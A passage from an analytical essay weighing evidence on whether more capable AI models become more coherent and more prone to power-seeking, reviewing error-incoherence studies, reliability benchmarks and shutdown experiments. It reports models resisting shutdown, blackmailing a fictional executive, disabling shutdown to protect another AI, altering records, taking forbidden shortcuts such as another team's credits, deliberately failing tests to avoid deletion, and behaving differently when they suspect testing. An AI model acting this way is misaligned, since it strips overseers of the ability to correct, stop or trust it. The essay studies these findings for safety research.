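The average squared miss is 17 for both pairs of arrows. The first pair has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 1, and the second has the reverse. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 6% for the first pair and 94% for the second.

Hägele and colleagues apply this to a fixed model that attempts each question many times. For a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. A result of 0 means the model always makes the same mistakes, and a result of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

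Error-incoherence is not the opposite of coherence in the expected-utility sense. An agent that takes the same circular taxi trip every day is consistent, but its preferences fit no utility function over cities. An agent that maximises expected utility may vary its behaviour, either because it is indifferent between two options or because being unpredictable gives it an advantage, as in rock-paper-scissors. Measuring error-incoherence also requires researchers to choose a correct answer, whereas expected-utility coherence concerns the agent's own preferences.

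The two are still connected, because random errors can produce cycles, as in the forced-choice tests, and an agent that makes too many errors can't carry out a long plan, whatever it prefers.

### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The experiments covered Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the graduate-level science set GPQA. They also attempted 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, which are graded by automatic tests, and answered safety questions on topics such as being switched off. Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

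Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning on the multiple-choice questions and with the number of actions on the software repairs. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the increase. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than the rest, but similar accuracy.

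Even this comparison's result could have another explanation. One critic suggested that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of a question's answer options than a short one. If so, the extra variation in answers would come from the question, not from anything that happens to a model as it thinks.

Unlike letting models ramble, increasing their reasoning budgets slightly lowered error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave them more chance to correct mistakes.

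Averaging several attempts helped more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. But an agent acting in the world often can't average over repeated attempts, because some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone.

The study didn't test why longer tasks produce more scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues suggest that random deviations build up unless something corrects them. For example, if each step adds an independent deviation with a variance of 0.01, the total variance after 100 steps is 1. If the system also removes half of its current deviation at every step, the variance never exceeds about 0.013. On this account, a system's consistency on long tasks depends on whether its ability to correct itself keeps up with the length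 of those tasks.

They also argue that almost none of the systems that change over time act as optimisers, so we shouldn't expect a model to become one without considerable effort. RobertM (2026) replies in a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that almost none of them write grammatical English either. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are putting considerable effort into models that can complete long tasks.

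### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

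Hägele and colleagues ran a separate experiment without most of the complications of real language models. They trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. The surface was a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions. The networks had 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 example paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points.

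Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. But the networks always chose the most likely next digit, so the variance comes from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same task.

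RobertM objects that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they were heading somewhere else. A commenter on the post thought the result was still some evidence that models learn the right target first, and that the open question was how strong.

### A survey about being a hot mess

The study's title comes from a 2023 proposal by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He tested it with a survey of 15 people. Four listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence and the remaining six by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations.

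The survey comes closer to measuring expected-utility coherence than the experiments do, because respondents judged how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour. But the same question also asked whether the entity was "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that an entity can be hard to describe with one utility function without undermining itself. A company with hundreds of projects is harder to describe with one goal than a thermostat is, even if it pursues each project well, whereas someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment is working against themselves. A ranking that mixes the two properties might show only that intelligent entities want more things. The survey also records the impressions of just 11 people, so it is weak evidence about how AI systems behave.

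### What a share of the error hides

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which gives a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 25%. A large model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04, which gives a total error of 0.06 and an error-incoherence of 67%. The large model is more accurate and varies less, but its error-incoherence is higher because its squared bias shrank by a larger proportion than its variance.

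This may explain much of the result for model size. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) examined how the formula scores single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. For one question, error-incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Graham and colleagues invented sets of nine attempts at a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code.

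| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 94% |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible error-incoherence score, higher than a model that spreads its answers evenly. This is because bias is zero in the formula when the most common answer is correct, so every mistake counts as variance.

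The same thing happens across a whole test. A question that a small model always gets wrong in the same way adds to its error but not to its variance. When a larger model learns the answer, that error disappears and variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error, even if the larger model is just as consistent on every other question.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families using four other measures, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, and also on GPQA, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures. Larger models in these families were therefore more consistent in the ordinary sense, but in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 a larger share of their errors on hard questions was inconsistent.

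The result for longer reasoning is harder to explain this way, because the formula tends to raise the share as accuracy improves, and accuracy was lower on the questions that took more reasoning.

### Does a wrong answer reveal a goal?

Hägele and colleagues asked whether future AI failures will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which they compare to bias, or like accidents, which they compare to variance. In a blog post about the study, they imagine an accident in which an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

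The comparison is loose for most of Hägele and colleagues' tests. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a strong bias, but probably only because it learned a wrong fact. RobertM notes that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would have an error-incoherence of zero, though nobody would call it a dangerous pursuer of goals. The safety questions are more relevant because their wrong answers describe unwanted behaviour. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example for its high variance. But the answers show only what a model says it would do, which may differ from what it does.

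High error-incoherence also doesn't rule out a steady goal. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so nearly all its error is variance. He asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to theirs. One of the study's authors replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same over time or across copies of the model.

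A commenter developed this defence further, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal best and would choose it every time, so its failures should be consistent. If the failures of capable systems are mostly random, that counts against the theory that AI becomes competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong goals.

This inference is reasonable for a system that acts on its goal during the tests, but as RobertM points out, it fails for a system that hides its goal. Such a system would give the intended answers during the tests, so only its random mistakes would show. The author replied that a deceptive system produces consistent unwanted outcomes and so counts as biased. That is correct only if the measurements include the situations in which the system stops hiding its goal.

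The authors conceded part of the criticism. One said that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence" for the measure, while the later text uses "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

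The most important caveat Hägele and colleagues raise is about the training objective. A model's bias combines its failure to do what training rewarded with the difference between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe that this difference was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, greater capability won't remove it, because a better-trained model gets better at doing what training rewarded.

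Suppose a model's only bias comes from a badly chosen reward, and its squared bias stays at 0.01. When the variance is 0.04, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 80%. If greater capability cuts the variance to 0.001, error-incoherence falls to about 9%, and the other 91% of the error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong thing. So even if most errors on today's tests are random, the errors of a more capable system could be mostly systematic.

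### Are newer models steadier?

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025. Measurements from 2026 show that models still act inconsistently on tasks that take many steps, but they don't establish that this inconsistency grows with capability.

Recent models are very consistent on short questions. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, 175 questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each question had a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously better answer. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another AI sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The models took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions.

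Graham and colleagues also found that training can damage this consistency without reducing capability. They trained GPT-4.1 further on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The new version often said it was Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" It scored 95% on a school mathematics test, compared with 94% for the original model.

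Longer tasks give a less tidy picture. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 research tasks that needed web browsing and file handling, and on 26 customer-service tasks. They attempted each task five times. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

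(2*p* − 1)².

The score is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 for one that succeeds three times out of five.

All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task. The models they tested usually took similar kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. An overall reliability score, which also covered factors such as sensitivity to rewording, improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did.

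The formula may favour weak models, because a model that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. If it improves until it succeeds three times out of five, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. We should therefore expect some inconsistency from a model that is partway through learning a task. Across three levels of difficulty in the research tasks, consistency typically rose steadily for some models and fell steadily for others, so harder tasks didn't always make results less consistent.

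METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

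These figures allow a rough estimate of error-incoherence. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. For one task of each kind, the errors are 0, 1 and 0.5, totalling 1.5. Only the mixed task has variance, which is 0.25, so error-incoherence is 0.25/1.5, or about 17%. Most of GPT-5's error on these tasks was systematic, presumably because some of them needed skills it lacked.

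Longer time horizons are evidence that models have become more consistent in absolute terms. Even rare mistakes add up over many steps, so a model that can do much longer tasks must make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them. METR reports that the length of the tasks models can complete 80% of the time has grown at a similar pace to the length they can complete 50% of the time. But it estimates both lengths from a single curve fitted to each model's results, so they aren't fully independent measurements.

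METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from the benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A model may therefore be much less dependable on ordinary work than on well-specified tasks of the same length.

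The newest models are harder to assess even on tidy tasks. METR considers its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

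## Do more capable models seek resources or resist shutdown more often?

A model that can stay on track through long tasks could also spend longer protecting itself or gathering resources. If instrumental convergence holds, it will do so when that helps it achieve its goals. Bostrom expected this prediction to become more useful as intelligence rises. Researchers have tested language models by giving them a task and then a chance to resist shutdown or take something that isn't theirs.

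### What would count as evidence

The rate of resistance to shutdown has to rise with capability across different assigned goals, since a high rate in one model doesn't show a trend. The prompt also mustn't request or hint at the behaviour, because a model that resists after such a prompt may only be following instructions.

Even a clear trend can mislead, because developers change their safety training from one model to the next. Suppose that without safety training, an older model would resist shutdown in 20% of tests and a newer one in 40%. If safety training prevents 90% of these cases in the older model and 99% in the newer, the measured rates are 2% and 0.4%. The measured rate has fallen by four-fifths, although the underlying tendency has doubled. Unless the models had the same safety training, a falling rate therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that more capable models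 are more inclined to resist shutdown. Nor does a rising rate, which could come from weaker safety training.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported an experiment in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

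This looks like the predicted trend, but the rate of shutdown resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Under the first instruction, Grok 4's rate was at least 70 percentage points higher than those of the other two leading models, a gap that is hard to attribute to capability.

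Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined the role of instructions more closely in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts for each version of the instructions. They counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even an attempt to submit answers early.

| What the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
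|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The clearest instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the resistance came from the models' attempts to complete their task and from unclear priority between the instructions. Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

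One commenter on the analysis argued that preventing shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, and that the models had given explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that a better prompt can fix a goal set by a prompt, which makes it much less worrying than a drive that a model carries from task to task. The commenter answered that an AI which rediscovered the value of survival in every new task would be almost as dangerous.

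The commenter is right that the thesis doesn't require a lasting survival drive. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off only because it can't win games once it is off. The commenter also expected this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as models train on longer tasks, which an experiment on three models can't test.

A model may also be unsure who sent an instruction. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and let models check each request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models did not comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in real developers' conversations.

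The researchers had also run the coding tests without giving the models any way to check the stop request. On command-line tasks, the rate of apparent resistance fell from 23% without the check to 0% with it for Anthropic's Fable 5, and from 47.5% to 11.7% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Part of this resistance was probably reasonable caution. When the researchers hid 32 fake stop requests in files that the models read, Qwen obeyed none and Fable 5 obeyed one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26.

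In the developers' conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses, or slightly under 1% of all responses, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case. Some responses gave unfinished work as the reason. There was no sign that stronger models did this more often. On command-line tasks, the three models with open weights had the highest rates, and the four others, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at or below 1.1%. But these models come from seven developers with different safety training.

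### Blackmail, fiction and awareness of being tested

In 2025 Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, which has higher stakes. It gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

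These figures measure what models do when researchers deliberately leave them no ethical way to achieve their goals. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that models preferred ethical means when they had them. When it published the study, Anthropic knew of no case of agentic misalignment in real use. The rates also offer little evidence that more capable models misbehave more often, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same rate as Opus 4.

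Ambiguous instructions are a less convincing explanation here. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's analysis pointed out that most models still blackmailed the executive when they were given no explicit goal and told that their replacement would have the same priorities. Shutdown no longer threatened an assigned task, so the instructions didn't obviously conflict. For the same reason, the result doesn't fit the simplest form of instrumental convergence, in which a model protects itself to complete its task.

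The models may instead have been imitating fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, perhaps because the model then relied less on the character that safety training had given it.

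The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs. A large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that training on text about AI affects how a model behaves under threat. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original blackmail, because the new material could have improved the model's behaviour whatever the cause.

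Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. If suspicion causes the difference, tests could understate how often models would behave this way in real situations. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so a falling rate of blackmail or similar behaviour in tests could partly reflect that skill.

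The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero on Anthropic's test. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, yet the model misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In separate experiments, training on scenarios resembling the test improved the test score without improving a broader measure of behaviour.

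A model's score on a familiar test can therefore improve much more than its general behaviour. Anthropic's later methods, such as training Claude to advise users on ethical dilemmas, did improve the broader measure. But in a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described newer kinds of failure, including agents that altered records or disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model.

### Gathering resources

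Fewer experiments give models a chance to acquire resources. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed eight models in a simulated world where every move uses energy and an agent with no energy dies. The prompt didn't set survival as a goal, but the models still sought out energy, and in one experiment they reproduced when they had plenty. However, the prompt nearly suggested this behaviour, because it described energy, death and reproduction and gave the agents almost nothing else to do.

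The researchers then put two nearly exhausted agents together with no energy source. Each could share its energy or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50%, and the other five models never did. Adding one sentence telling GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game reduced its rate to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind.

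Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't support this well. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. In another experiment, the agents were told to cross a lethal area to collect treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, while GPT-4o and three smaller models did so only a third of the time. By that measure, the stronger models mostly showed less self-preservation.

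*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven more realistic computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget, or finishing an analysis before a machine was due to shut down. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or overriding the shutdown. The prompt never pointed out the shortcut. Models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

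The researchers also varied the conditions. The figures below each come from 210 runs.

| Shortcut | Approved route | Models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | Open | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | Open | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence in these studies for the mechanism behind instrumental convergence. Permission was the same in both, and the models almost stopped taking the shortcut once it no longer helped with the task. Making the task more important did not change how often they took it. Test awareness seems unlikely to explain the pattern, since the researchers found clear signs of it in only 11 runs, although models may detect a test without any sign of it in their output.

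The evidence for a trend with capability is much weaker. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the shortcuts, so even the models that took them didn't do so for every assigned goal.

The wording of the prompt can also affect how often models scheme. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the model's goals. The team noted that businesses rarely use such language. But the computer scientist Dawn Song told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI with which it had a good relationship.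 Saving another AI doesn't obviously help with an assigned task, so this may be closer to an imitation of human loyalty than to instrumental convergence.

### Comparing models across generations

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) directly compared self-preservation with a measure of capability across 23 models. Each model saw benchmark scores for an AI system in use and a slightly better replacement, and was asked whether to switch. It answered once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model favoured keeping the old system in the first role and switching in the second.

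Most models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. A model answering at random would do it in 25%, so the lower scores are hard to interpret. A model might also argue for whichever system it was playing without having any tendency to resist shutdown.

The researchers found no dependence on general capability, which they measured with the GPQA science questions. The correlation with GPQA scores is about −0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero with 23 models. Successive versions of one OpenAI model didn't show a steady trend either.

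| Measure | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5.1 Chat | GPT-5.2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score | 68.6% | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| Self-preservation rate | 31.8% | 20.3% | 61.3% |

Zhang and colleagues tested actions instead of recommendations, using 15 models released up to late 2026. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person left an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or hand its work to a replacement. The agents delayed, resisted or argued against the outcome the person needed in 26.4% of runs. They did so most often, in 69% of runs, when the decision was whether to give up access or computing power. Decisions about accepting shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine kinds tested.

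Rates rose from older to newer models in some families and fell in others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of all 15 models, at 64%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked ninth and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol both had lower rates than the much older GPT-4o mini. But Claude Haiku rose from tenth place in version 4.5 to second in version 5.5, at 61%.

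The result for Haiku 5.5 depends on what counts as self-preservation. In 43% of the cases labeled self-preservation, it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers classed this as delay, but many users would welcome it. Haiku tried to interfere with the process that would remove or restrict it in 4% of these cases, or about 2% of all its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 46% of its self-preservation cases, or about 29% of all its runs.

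Zhang and colleagues also tested why agents resist. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no consequences. Agents resisted and the required outcome didn't happen in 24% of runs when the threat was permanent deletion, compared with 12% when it was restriction. These results suggest that some agents respond to what will happen to them, not only to unclear instructions.

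Other results suggest different motives. Agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Awareness of being tested probably wasn't the main cause. In 95% of runs, Kimi K3 noted in its private reasoning that the scenario was likely a test, but it still showed self-preservation in 29%.

### Comparing models with the same training

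None of these comparisons between generations separates capability from safety training. The simplest way to separate them is to vary how long a single model reasons. When Migliarini and colleagues did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, its self-preservation rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 54.8% with a medium amount and 37.9% with a lot. If extra reasoning is a fair proxy for capability, this is the opposite of the predicted trend. But the extra reasoning may simply have helped the model identify the most defensible answer.

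Researchers can also follow a model through training. Most developers publish only the finished version, but the makers of OLMo 3 also release intermediate ones. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested these on 76 prompts from a benchmark created in 2025 by Yufei He and colleagues. They had designed it to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models pursue instrumental goals more often. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning aimed at, for example, evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour.

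| Stage of training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38.2% | Not tested |
| Early in reinforcement learning (highest rate) | 46.1% | Not tested |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 22.4% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could check, as in mathematics and coding. The rate stopped rising and ended below its starting point in both models, which suggests that rewarding results does not always strengthen instrumental reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that Claude's behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even without their new safety material. However, Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model gains little from resources or survival when its reward depends only on a correct answer to a maths problem.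 Training on long projects, where resources matter, could have a different effect.

The test also has weaknesses. Some prompts invite the behaviour, including one that asks for steps humans might not immediately notice. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Answers also had a length limit. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer, so some later answers may have stopped before they reached a plan.

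Comparing the two sizes comes closest to testing the claim, because both models went through the same kind of training. The larger model had the higher rate at both stages, as the claim predicts. At the end of training, only the larger model produced instrumental reasoning on 13 prompts, and only the smaller did on 5. If the two models were equally prone to it, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten. The result hints at the predicted trend, but it comes from one pair of models and concerns what they wrote, not what they did.

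## Is the comparison with thermodynamics sound, and might AI never reach the limit?

Experiments on language models haven't found a steady rise in power-seeking with capability, and the results on coherence depend on how researchers measure it. A defender of the two predictions could answer that people can rely on a good theory before such measurements confirm it, just as physicists trust the laws of thermodynamics enough to reject designs for perpetual motion machines without building them. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how much trust expected utility theory deserves.

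### What had the theory predicted?

In a written conversation about why Yudkowsky was so confident that advanced AI would steer towards outcomes, Ngo asked him whether the successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much better evidence, since human brains that evolved for life on the savanna also got people to the moon. By expected utility he meant something very simple that such brains do, which is to want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and combine the two to choose.

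Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions people had made with the theory that had then come true. Yudkowsky said there were few, because people had usually already reached the same conclusions through common sense. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. No other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, though a sceptic will say that everyone already knew it.

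Ngo accepted this, but pointed out that evolutionary theory has also led to many surprising predictions, and he expected a deep theory of intelligent behaviour to do the same. He argued that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that testing predictions made in advance is about the only reliable protection against this.

Yudkowsky answered that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. He argued that anyone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will end up relying on some other, unstated theory. Ngo thought that, with so few examples, it was a more serious problem that the theory had made no successful predictions about either one.

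They also disagreed about what would count as a success. Yudkowsky asked whether probability was a deep theory, and Ngo said it was. When asked for a novel prediction it had made, Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many independent random quantities behave. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, such as methods for deciding when to stop searching. He thought this would be an easy claim to make and would have little to do with what happens inside an advanced AI.

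He did forecast that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to features of outcomes and to the ways events could unfold. He expected that, by default, it will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans.

Later measurements support part of Yudkowsky's forecast. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued a lottery closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. But the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested didn't do better work when it would lead to an outcome they had ranked highly. Effort is arguably one of the limited resources in Yudkowsky's forecast, so this result counts against the forecast, at least for those models.

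Yudkowsky considered his claims about AI less firmly established than thermodynamics. If thermodynamics settled the matter, he said, he would just reply, "Oh, that's a perpetual motion machine. You can't build one of those." He lacks a detailed theory with a record of correct predictions, so he says how things look to him and watches for surprises. In a later conversation with Ngo, he counted the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for Dario Amodei's views because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it. But he doesn't think people have to wait for successful predictions before they can be confident in a view.

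Yudkowsky is right that a theory can earn support from facts people already knew. But the facts he cites are so general that they also fit agents with wide gaps in their preferences, which still want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. To forecast how closely an AI will fit a single utility function, we need evidence that distinguishes agents with such gaps from agents that fit one closely.

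### Engines and bacteria

Some readers of the conversation defended the comparison with thermodynamics more strongly than Yudkowsky had. One said that if they were shown an engine that beat the Carnot limit, which is the maximum share of heat that an engine can turn into work, they would look for a hidden source of energy before doubting the theory. For an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%.

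Another reader pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines. An electric motor isn't bound by it and can turn well over half of its energy into work. Similarly, von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem applies only to agents that meet its axioms. People dispute whether a given AI meets the axioms, and confidence in the theorem doesn't resolve that dispute.

One reader did propose a new test of the theory, on bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, because either may be scarce. If making B from A uses a unit of energy, a bacterium that runs both reactions at once wastes energy, like the passenger taking taxis in a circle. The reader predicted that we can give each substance a value, *v*, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The two reactions then require

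*v*(B) ≥ *v*(A) + *v*(energy) and *v*(A) ≥ *v*(B).

Both can hold only if energy has no positive value, so a cell that needs energy should switch one of the reactions off.

The reader allowed for exceptions, such as cells that burn energy to respond faster to changes. A critic thought this meant that nothing could disprove the theory. The reader replied that each exception should lead biologists to a useful function they had missed, and that finding no such function would be strong evidence against the theory. This is a fair test, but success in evolved cells would be only indirect evidence about trained AI.

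### When something else happens first

A correct theory can still lead to a bad forecast if events happen differently than expected. Yudkowsky's early writing emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own ability to make improvements. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without this process, by using a great deal of computing power.

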